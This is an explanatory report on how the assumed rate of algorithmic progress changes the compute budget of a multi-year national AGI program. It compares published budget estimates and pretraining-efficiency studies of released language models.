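# How the assumed rate of algorithmic progress changes the budget of a multi-year AGI program

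## How algorithmic progress enters an AGI budget

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. A government that plans to build one over five or ten years has to estimate how much computation it will need, which depends on how good the methods will be by the time the largest training job starts. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training computation needed to reach a fixed capability. It comes from better data and training methods as well as better algorithms, so some authors call it "software progress" instead. Its speed is very uncertain. Across the studies that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has collected, the error bars run from about 1.1x to 300x a year.

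### What a training run costs

A training run is the computing job that produces a model. Thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. The second stage, post-training, turns the pretrained model into a usable system. This stage now includes a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The unit of computation for both stages is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly a single addition or multiplication.

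*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what a US national program could buy. It reports that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days if the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed. Renting them at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour would cost between $105 million and $210 million.

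Denain and Wu (2026) used the same rental range in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to price the runs of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Their main finding, which matters more for a budget, is that most spending on research computing goes to experiments, synthetic data generation and models that never ship, rather than to the final training run that yields the released model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Three companies make a small sample, but a budget that covers only the final run could easily be too small by a factor of four to ten. Salaries are an additional expense. In an earlier Epoch AI study of frontier models, research staff accounted for 29–49% of development cost, hardware for 47–67% and energy for 2–6%.

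Algorithmic progress directly lowers the cost of the final training run. It is a separate and doubtful assumption that it also reduces spending on experiments, because developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments.

### Dollars, chips and algorithms

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes training as two conversions. Hardware price-performance, the computation that a dollar buys, converts dollars into FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency then converts FLOP into the performance of the finished model. Spending, hardware and algorithms can all change from year to year, and gains in the last two multiply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips and algorithms together cut the cost by about 3.8x a year, but the dollar figures alone cannot separate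 their contributions.

In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the record cost of a training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

For hardware, Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 1.3x as much computing speed each year. This may be low for recent years. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips purchased between 2023 and 2025 grew about 49% a year after inflation (90% interval 36–66%). It barely grew until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. The calculation uses peak speeds from specification sheets and values Google's and Amazon's chips near production cost, a price an outside buyer would not get. Over five years the two rates give 3.7x and 7.3x, so the choice between them changes a budget by a factor of two, a modest error compared with the one that algorithms can introduce.

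### Effective compute

Researchers put hardware and algorithms on one scale by using effective compute, which is physical training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained since a base year. Suppose a program does a 10^26 FLOP training run next year, with algorithms that need a third as much computation as this year's. The result should match what this year's algorithms would achieve with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the program pays for 10^26 FLOP and gets 3 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, with this year as the base year. Any effective compute figure needs a stated base year, because the value for the same physical run depends on which year is used.

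The definition must also specify how to measure "the same result". One choice is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Another is a score on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, or on a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. These measures can show different amounts of progress, because a change in post-training can raise a model's benchmark scores a great deal without changing its pretraining loss.

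Multiplying by a single factor also assumes that an improvement is worth the same at every size of run. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that the efficiency gain grows as developers use more computation. For those, a factor measured on small runs understates the gain on large ones, so a figure like "3x" is incomplete without the scale it applies to.

### Converting between rates

The annual rate is the factor by which the required computation falls in a year. At 3x a year, a task that needs 9 × 10^26 FLOP today needs 3 × 10^26 in a year and 10^26 in two. Many papers give a halving time instead, the time in which the requirement drops by half. For an annual rate r:

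halving time in months = 12 × log 2 / log r

At 3x a year, the doubling time is about 7.6 months. Forecasters often prefer orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because they can add them instead of multiplying rates. A rate of 3x a year is log10(3), or about 0.48, orders of magnitude a year.

| Annual rate | Requirement after one year | Halving time | Orders of magnitude a year | Time to a tenfold fall |
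|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 77% | 32 months | 0.11 | 8.8 years |
| 2x | 50% | 12 months | 0.30 | 3.3 years |
| 3x | 33% | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 2.1 years |
| 5x | 20% | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 1.4 years |
| 10x | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 1 year |

Percentage reductions can make algorithmic progress look faster than it is. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019. That is a factor of 43 over seven years, or about 1.7x a year. A later study they cite found a much faster rate for image classification, with the requirement halving every nine months (2.5x a year).

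### Fixed-target and parity programs

The effect of a faster rate on the budget depends on the program's goal. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, where a given performance costs less over time, from a performance effect, where a given sum buys more performance. A fixed-target program aims at a set level of capability and benefits from the access effect. A parity program aims to match the best developers, whatever level they reach, and those developers also benefit from the performance effect.

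If the final run for a fixed target would cost $1 billion today, and hardware improves 1.3x a year, waiting a year cuts the cost to $256 million with algorithmic progress of 3x a year and to $77 million with 10x.

The catch-up rate is the rate at which the cost of matching an existing capability falls. Part of that fall comes from imitation, such as distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% as much computation to train. These savings depend on someone having already trained the larger model, so a program that intends to be first to AGI cannot plan on them.

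The rate of algorithmic progress may not affect the budget of a parity program. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. If algorithms improve by a factor *a* each year, the leaders' effective compute grows by 5 × *a*. A program with the same algorithms also gets the factor *a*, so it has to buy enough chips to increase its training computation 5x a year. If hardware provides 1.3x more computation per dollar each year, the program's training bill grows about 3.8x a year, whether *a* is 2 or 10. Company accounts show growth of the same order. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, although those totals include the cost of serving customers.

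The cancellation holds only if the program has the leaders' algorithms. Companies keep their best methods private, and a program whose methods are a year old must make up the difference with more chips. If algorithms improve 3x a year, it needs three times the leaders' computation, and if they improve 10x, it needs ten times. Faster algorithmic progress therefore makes parity more expensive for a government without access to the leading laboratories' methods.

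Algorithmic progress may also push up the leaders' own spending. After DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the computation of comparable models, many commentators predicted that demand for chips would fall. An Epoch AI essay argued that demand would rise, because better algorithms make each large run more rewarding and because buyers may spend more in total on cheaper AI as it replaces other inputs such as labour. The essay points out that spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold during years of rapid algorithmic progress. This shows that efficiency does not have to reduce spending, but it is weaker evidence that efficiency caused the rise, since investors had other reasons to buy chips. The essay also gives the main counterexample, which is that computing's share of US output climbed to about 1% by 2000 and then declined as the market became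 saturated.

Spending is still growing for now. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in 2023. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that the company told the US securities regulator it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. A parity program would have to match only the part that goes into research and training, because much of the capacity will serve paying customers. The leading companies can raise their research and training spending whenever they like.

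### Training efficiency and running price

Running a finished model, called inference, is a separate expense from training and has its own cost trend. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running them. The best-publicised figures on AI getting cheaper are for inference, and it is easy to apply them to training by mistake.

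Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games over time. The price fell 47% a quarter, or 13x a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found declines of 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level of performance.

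The price of using a model depends on the seller's margin and the cost of chips as well as the model's efficiency. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls at 75x a year at first and at 4.7x a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these factors. Among the best-value models of 2024 and 2025, the price of a given score fell 5.3x a year on science questions and 11.7x on competition mathematics. They then looked only at open-weight models, because any company can download and host them and competition should therefore keep prices near cost. Among these models, prices fell 4.6x and 4.7x a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attributed about 3x a year to algorithms, with 90% intervals spanning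 roughly 1.4x to 7.9x.

Even the hardware adjustment is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware becomes 30% cheaper each year, which raises performance per dollar by a factor of 1.43. Berg and Ho's 1.3x means 30% more performance per dollar, which is only a 23% fall in cost. With 1.3x, the algorithmic remainder would be closer to 3.5x.

The remainder still reflects the operations needed to run a model rather than to train one. Developers routinely trade one kind of efficiency for the other. They can train a small model for much longer than its size warrants, which makes training more expensive and every later answer cheaper. Distillation also lowers the price of running a model, but the expense of the large model it depends on is counted separately. A planner who used 13x as the algorithmic rate would be treating price cuts as research progress, and would count hardware improvements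 twice if the budget also applied its usual 1.3x for hardware.

Running costs enter a training budget through reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate enormous numbers of attempted solutions. Part of the cost of post-training is therefore the cost of inference. That cost is rising at the frontier, where Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on their benchmarks became between 3x and 18x more expensive each year, because newer models are larger and reason longer before they answer.

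## What published program budgets assume about algorithms

Four published estimates give the cost of building AGI or of keeping up with the companies trying to build it. Only one includes an annual rate of algorithmic progress. Berg and Ho calculated what a US national project could buy, and a Brussels think tank estimated the cost of a European laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre. The other two estimates forecast company spending, which a government could use to judge how much it would have to match. They come from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* and a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop.

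### Budgets with no term for algorithms

Berg and Ho start from the share of US GDP spent on earlier national projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, and NASA cost about 0.8% at the peak of the Apollo program. In 2025, those shares equal $122 billion and $244 billion a year. In their main calculation, Berg and Ho assume that the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, $732 billion in all, and then uses every chip it has bought for a single training run.

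| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money for hardware | 80% of $244 billion | $195 billion a year |
| Three years of purchases | A dollar buys 1.3x more speed each year (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) | What $779 billion would buy at first-year prices |
| Peak speed | 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second |
| Lower precision | 8-bit arithmetic, twice as fast as 16-bit | 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP per second |
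| Utilization | 40% of peak speed | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP per second |
| Length of run | 100 days | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

At the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the result is half as large, about 6 × 10^28 FLOP. The rate of hardware progress matters little over such a short period. If price-performance improved 1.49x a year instead of 1.3x, the run would be 18% larger.

Berg and Ho also tried a second route, in which the government pools most of the AI chips in the United States. They projected a stock equal to 27 million Nvidia H100s and put the resulting run at about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline figure, 2 × 10^29, lies between the two results and is about 10,000 times the computation that went into GPT-4. (With 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, 27 million H100s would actually deliver about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, so the headline figure is the safer one to use.)

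The budget could leave a realistic share of computing for experiments. If the project bought each year's chips in January and kept them running, the final run would use about 15% of the computing available over the three years, leaving about 85% for the experiments that produce better algorithms. Final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai took a similar share of research computing, 10–23%.

However, the calculation leaves out any gains from those experiments, because no step in it depends on how efficiently the project trains its model. The closest is the switch to 8-bit arithmetic, since developers had to learn how to train at lower precision, but this increases the number of operations the chips perform without reducing the number a given capability needs. The result is therefore an amount of computation, with no estimate of what the trained model could do.

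This omission does not undermine Berg and Ho's estimate that a national project could get about two years ahead of the existing trend in computing, because better algorithms would help the project and the companies alike. It matters a great deal, however, to anyone who uses the "10,000 times GPT-4" figure to budget for AGI. Treating that figure as the full difference between GPT-4 and the project's model implicitly assumes that algorithms have not improved since GPT-4. At 3x a year, algorithmic improvements between the article's publication in July 2025 and a training run at the end of 2027 would multiply effective compute by about 16.

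The European plan has the same gap, although its authors have more to say about algorithms. In 2024 Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, proposed that the EU spend €30–35 billion over three years on an institute for trustworthy AI. They wrote for the International Center for Future Generations, now the Centre for Future Generations. Their itemised total is €31.5 billion:

- €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", at €65,000 each
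- €5 billion for the connections between chips
- €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year
- €1.5 billion for energy
- €1 billion for other operations

The notes behind these figures cover chip prices, network mark-ups, electricity and salaries, but contain no assumptions about efficiency. The budget includes no hardware improvement during the program because the institute buys its chips at a single price, and it leaves out algorithmic progress because the target is a number of chips. Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 chips so that the institute's infrastructure could compete with that of the leading private companies by 2026. They based the number on what those companies had on order. OpenAI and xAI expected sites with 100,000 GB200s by 2025, and Google DeepMind had ordered at least 400,000.

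Juijn and colleagues do not expect the institute to have the leaders' algorithms. They write that American companies can draw on years of confidential algorithmic progress, and they advise the EU not to compete with them on current methods. The institute would instead divide its resources among three to ten research programs, each pursuing a neglected approach. That may be a sensible way to do research, but the budget does not include the extra chips the institute would need if its methods lagged. If they were a year behind and the annual rate of algorithmic progress were 3x, matching the leaders would take 600,000 superchips, and the cost of chips, networks and buildings would rise from €24.5 billion to more than €70 billion. Splitting the chips among several programs would widen the shortfall. The plan could still succeed if one of the neglected approaches turned out to be far more efficient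 than current methods, but that amounts to a bet on a very high rate of algorithmic progress, which Juijn and colleagues do not quantify.

In the same document, Juijn and colleagues also say that algorithmic progress seems to be accelerating. They cite GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that performed comparably to the original GPT-4 at a price 100 to 200 times lower. They acknowledge that price is an imperfect indicator of algorithmic efficiency. The prices compared are also for inference, not training.

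After DeepSeek's success with relatively few resources, the think tank returned to the subject in *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that reinforcement learning and other newer techniques have opened the field to new entrants, and that the richest developer will not automatically win. If so, the institute might need less computation than the first plan assumed, or might get more from the same amount. The estimate nevertheless remained at €30–35 billion. The paper warns that this sum covers only the first three years, and that AI chips last about four years on average. A ten-year program would have to replace its chips at least twice.

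*Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by Reddel and Pataki, warns that catching up will become more expensive the longer the EU waits. This is true for a program that aims to match the leaders if they increase their computing faster than its price falls, but a fixed target becomes cheaper to reach over time.

### Projections that count algorithms

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner projected progress over the four years after GPT-4, to the end of 2027, by adding up orders of magnitude. He assumed that physical training computation and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. For algorithmic efficiency, that is 3.2x a year, or 100x over the four years. He took this rate from published studies of image classifiers and language models and put a wide range around it, from one to three orders of magnitude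 over the four years, or 1.8x to 5.6x a year.

Aschenbrenner's best guess for the whole period is that effective compute grows by about five orders of magnitude, within a range of three to six. Algorithms supply two of the five. He considered another two from bigger clusters very likely. The fifth depends on a cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he called plausible.

The projection also includes gains from "unhobbling", to which Aschenbrenner assigns no number. This is his word for methods that get more useful work out of a model after pretraining, including post-training, step-by-step reasoning, access to tools, and software that organises a model's work on a long task. He cites an Epoch AI survey in which such techniques typically improved results on many benchmarks as much as multiplying training computation by 5 to 30 would. He keeps these gains separate because they are hard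 to express on the same scale as gains from computing and algorithmic efficiency, but judges them at least roughly as large as either.

A planner who takes only the 0.5 orders of magnitude a year from this essay will understate the progress Aschenbrenner expected from better methods. If unhobbling adds another 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the combined rate is 10x a year. Aschenbrenner never adds the two, and it is doubtful that anyone should, because some gains from unhobbling may come only once and others help with some tasks far more than with others. Still, adding them would make the assumed gain each year about three times as large.

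A later essay, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, gives the costs. Its table lists the GPT-4 cluster of 2022 at about $500 million, clusters around 2026 at tens of billions, clusters around 2028 at hundreds of billions, and one around 2030 at more than $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner counts the cost of the whole cluster, while many estimates count the cost of renting chips for one training run. He argues that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and that developers also need it for experiments and failed runs.

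The assumed rate of hardware improvement is 1.35x a year. At that rate, a cluster 10,000 times as powerful as GPT-4's would cost about $450 billion after eight years, less than half of the essay's $1 trillion. The higher cost implies either slower improvement, about 1.22x a year, or large additional expenses, such as the new power plants the essay mentions. Aschenbrenner describes all of these numbers as very rough.

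The cost table tracks only the growth of physical computing, not algorithmic progress. Aschenbrenner accounts for algorithms in a separate judgement that AGI will probably need a cluster costing about $100 billion or less, with the trillion-dollar cluster as a fallback if AGI proves harder. He gives no calculation for the $100 billion, but it depends heavily on the first essay, where he expects algorithms to contribute a factor of 100. Without that factor, a run with the same effective compute would need 100 times as many chips.

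*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, treats algorithms in yet another way. It projects that the leading AI company's computing will grow 3.4x a year to the end of 2027. Growth in world supply accounts for 2.25x a year, and the company's rising share of that supply accounts for the rest. Price-performance improves about 1.4x a year, so the company's spending must rise about 2.4x a year. The resulting annual bills are $6 billion in 2024, $16 billion in 2025, $40 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027.

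Algorithmic progress doesn't affect those bills. It appears as a multiplier on the speed of AI research once AI systems do much of the work. The multiplier is 4x in the first quarter of 2027, then 10x, 50x and finally 2,000x in the last quarter. It measures the pace of research relative to normal, not annual progress, so a budget can't use it without also assuming a normal rate. If that rate were 3x a year, three months at 4x would bring a full year's progress and cut computing needs to a third. Dean calls the section on how the company divides its computing a best guess, and warns that both that section and the cost projections depend on the scenario's rapid progress.

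Dean expects research experiments to grow from 4% of the company's computing in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, while the share for training runs falls from 40% to 20%. Whatever one thinks of the forecast's multipliers, a government that budgets for fast algorithmic progress, and expects its own researchers to achieve it, should plan to spend more on experiments.

### The budgets against company spending in 2026

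Enough time has passed to check the spending in these estimates. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion annualized. OpenAI is spending more. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

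Dean's forecast has held up well. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 spending on cloud computing at $16 billion, exactly as forecast, and the $50 billion for 2026 is 25% above the forecast for that year. Aschenbrenner expected total investment in AI of about $500 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI expected capital spending alone to approach $1 trillion on an annualized basis. These comparisons support the assumptions about money and chips, but they do not test the assumptions about algorithms, which do not enter the spending figures.

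The European budget is the most out of date. The institute's 200,000 GB200 superchips would equal about one million H100s, since each contains two B200 chips and, by Dean's figures, a B200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic probably had at least one million. If the institute had opened on time, at the start of 2026, it would have had roughly as much computing power as Anthropic and much less than OpenAI. Epoch AI also expected both companies' computing power to grow about fourfold during 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would have nearly seven million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and the institute would have about 15% as many.

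The entire three-year European budget, roughly $35 billion, is less than Anthropic would spend on computing in one year at its third-quarter pace. Three years at that pace, with no growth, would cost $120 billion. If training still took about 60% of Anthropic's computing bill, as it did in 2025, training would cost about $72 billion, around twice the European budget.

If Anthropic's spending continued to grow 4x a year from $40 billion, it would total $840 billion over three years. OpenAI's, growing 3x a year from $50 billion, would total $650 billion. Berg and Ho's Apollo-scale project, at $732 billion, falls between the two. In July 2025 a project of that size looked like a national effort, far too large for any single company, but one leading company would now spend about that much over three years if recent growth continued.

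A parity program therefore needs a rule for following the leaders, such as matching the largest developer's training computation each year, and a range of cost forecasts instead of a fixed budget. Even the starting point is uncertain, because companies disclose so little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

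Company spending is also an imperfect measure of how much computation it buys. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year deals. A government that signed long contracts or built its own data centers might get the same computation for less than $40 billion a year, but it would have to order early. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% in 2026 because supply was tight. None of the four estimates includes a year in which computing becomes more expensive, though Berg and Ho list price effects among the difficulties they left out, and Aschenbrenner notes that shortages might push up chip prices.

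A company's compute probably cannot keep growing fourfold a year through a five- or ten-year program. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and they have grown faster than the industry by increasing their share. Epoch AI illustrates the limit with two companies that together start with 20% and grow a third faster than the total. They would hold about 80% within five years, and after that could grow only as fast as chip production. Sustaining fourfold annual growth would require world spending on AI infrastructure to more than double each year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's construction program that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. A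 parity budget should allow for a slowdown in its later years, but not count on an early one.

The table lists the assumptions behind each estimate. The hardware rates are similar, but the algorithmic column contains only one annual rate and one set of multipliers.

| Estimate | Budget | Duration | Target | Hardware rate | Algorithmic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, Manhattan scale | $122 billion a year | 3 years | One run of about 6 × 10^28 FLOP | 1.3x a year | None |
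| Berg and Ho, Apollo scale | $244 billion a year | 3 years | One run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.3x a year | None |
| Juijn and colleagues | €30–35 billion in total | 3 years | Infrastructure competitive with leading companies by 2026 | None; one purchase price | None |
| Situational Awareness | About $100 billion or less for an AGI cluster; over $1 trillion if AGI is harder | Effective compute to 2027; cluster costs to about 2030 | AGI | 1.35x a year | About 3.2x a year (range 1.8x to 5.6x), with post-training extra and unquantified |
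| Dean | $6 billion in 2024, rising to $100 billion in 2027 | 4 years | Leading company's path to superintelligence | About 1.4x a year | No annual rate in the costs; research speed multiplied by 4x to 2,000x during 2027 |

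## Pretraining rates estimated from released models

Aschenbrenner's 3.2x, the only annual rate among those four estimates, came from studies of released models, as did most other published rates. Researchers look up each model's release date, training computation and performance, then estimate how fast the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen. Since 2024, such studies have produced central estimates from about 3x to 60x a year. They mostly measure pretraining, because developers seldom publish how much computation post-training takes.

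### Two methods

One method fixes a level of capability and tracks the lowest training compute used to reach it. If the first model to reach a benchmark score took 10^25 FLOP, and another model reaches it a year later with 2 × 10^24, the rate over that year is 5x. With several record-holders, the researcher fits a line through them and reads the rate from its slope. This method requires almost no theory, but each line is based on a handful of models.

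The other method fits an equation to all the models at once. It estimates the effect of extra computation from models that share the same algorithms, and the effect of a year of research from models that used similar amounts of computation but were released at different dates. If a year of research raises performance as much as six times the computation would, the annual rate is 6x. This method can use far more of the data than the first, but researchers have to assume the form of the equation. The two effects are also hard to separate, because developers improved their algorithms and bought more chips in the same years.

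### The estimates

The usual baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that predicts pretraining loss from a model's number of parameters, N, and its amount of training data, D:

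loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then assumed that each parameter and each unit of data became more effective by a fixed percentage each year, and estimated that percentage. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8x reduction per year (1.8x to 5.3x).

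Most later writers round this to 3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, cites a 2024 study for a similar range, 2x to 6x. That same month, Epoch AI reported a recalculation on updated data that left the central figure at 3x but widened the interval to 1.5x–64x. A planner who quotes the original interval therefore greatly understates the uncertainty in the rate.

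Progress was also uneven, which a steady annual percentage doesn't show. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to almost two years of average progress. At 2.8x a year, that is a factor of nearly eight from one invention. A five-year program might see one such jump or none.

Loss on old collections of text says little about what current models can do, and individual benchmarks have the opposite problem. They saturate within a year or two, after which the best models all score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. The same approach produces the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then fitted this equation:

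capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more computation, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. The annual rate of algorithmic progress is e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the yearly increase in b.

To estimate k, the researchers needed models that used the same recipe but different amounts of computation. Only Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a rate of about 6x. Taken separately, the three families gave 5x, 4x and 20x, and the uncertainty across them ranges from 1x to 50x. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

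They also tried several alternatives on the same collection of models:

- Following the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable models, gave 9x, with estimates from 3x to 40x.
- Estimating k from every model with known computation gave 2.7x or 3.5x, depending on which frontier they followed. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have better algorithms as well as more computation, and the method credits computation with both.
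- An ordinary regression of capability on computation and date gave 20x, with a 95% interval of 7x to 40x.
- The fixed-level method gave a median of 10x, with individual levels ranging from 2x to 400x.

One dataset therefore supports central estimates from 2.7x to 20x, depending mostly on how much of the improvement the researcher attributes to computation and how much to time.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures it on software tasks. The following calculation uses round numbers close to the paper's. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3x a year. Within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, ten times the computation made the horizon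 about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, a 3.3x longer horizon takes about 14 times the effective compute. If developers increased their physical computation 4x a year, algorithms must have supplied the other 3.4x, or 2.7x if developers increased it 5x.

The paper's own figure is 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of about 2x to 37x. Epoch AI's list of estimates rounds it to 3x. The 3.5x figure closely matches the 2024 baseline, but the interval is so wide that the match could easily be luck. Whitfill and colleagues advise caution because their estimate of the value of extra computation comes from only two model families.

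*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the largest dataset, with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measures performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, and gives each major developer its own term in the equation. Progress shared by the whole field multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first part of the period and the last. The midpoints of those two parts are about 1.6 years apart, so the annual rate is roughly 3.4x.

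That figure is less reliable than a sample of 809 models would suggest. The regression shows no further gain after the middle part of the period, October 2023 to June 2024. Among the 122 models from major developers, the coefficients imply a gain of 2.2x over the full 1.6 years, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. They imply about 50x for the half of those models trained with the most computation and 1.7x for the other half.

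The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher applied the fixed-level method to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of training computation and a composite of benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The median across capability levels was 16x a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. The mean, with weights that Scher chose by judgment, was about 60x a year, a halving time of two months.

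The median is the better number to use. At one capability level the line implies a rate of 30,000x a year, and Epoch AI treats results like that as obvious outliers. Without that level, Scher's weights give about 25x. Scher expected 20x for the following year rather than 60x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

| Study | Models | Method | Central annual rate | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
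| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Over 200 evaluations, 2012–2023 | Equation | About 3x | 1.8x–5.3x at first; 1.5x–64x on updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | 179 scored models; k from 12 | Equation | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Same, k from all models | Those with known computation | Equation | 2.7x–3.5x | 1.1x–6.5x |
| Same, ordinary regression | Those with known computation | Equation | 20x | 7x–40x |
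| Same, direct observation | 6 to 12 models per level | Fixed level | 10x (median) | 2x–400x across levels |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR's models, without Chinese ones | Equation | 3.5x | 2x–37x |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | Equation with developer terms | About 3.4x (7.5x over 1.6 years) | None given for the rate |
| MIRI | Models from 2023–2025 | Fixed level | 16x (median); about 60x (weighted mean) | 2x–200x around Scher's own guess of 20x |

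None of these datasets includes a model released in 2026.

### Why the estimates disagree

Small changes in k, the assumed value of computation, have large effects because the equation divides by k and then takes an exponential. With b rising by 0.297 a year in both cases, the Rosetta Stone calculation gives an annual rate of 4.4x for Llama 2's k of 0.20 and 12x for Llama 3.1's k of 0.12. The 6x in the table depends on averaging three values of k, all from one company's models.

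More model families would help, but the leading companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, so researchers have to estimate it. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Their estimate comes from an outside source whose figures they call highly uncertain. When they repeated the analysis without the models whose estimates came from that source, computation remained the main driver of progress at the frontier.

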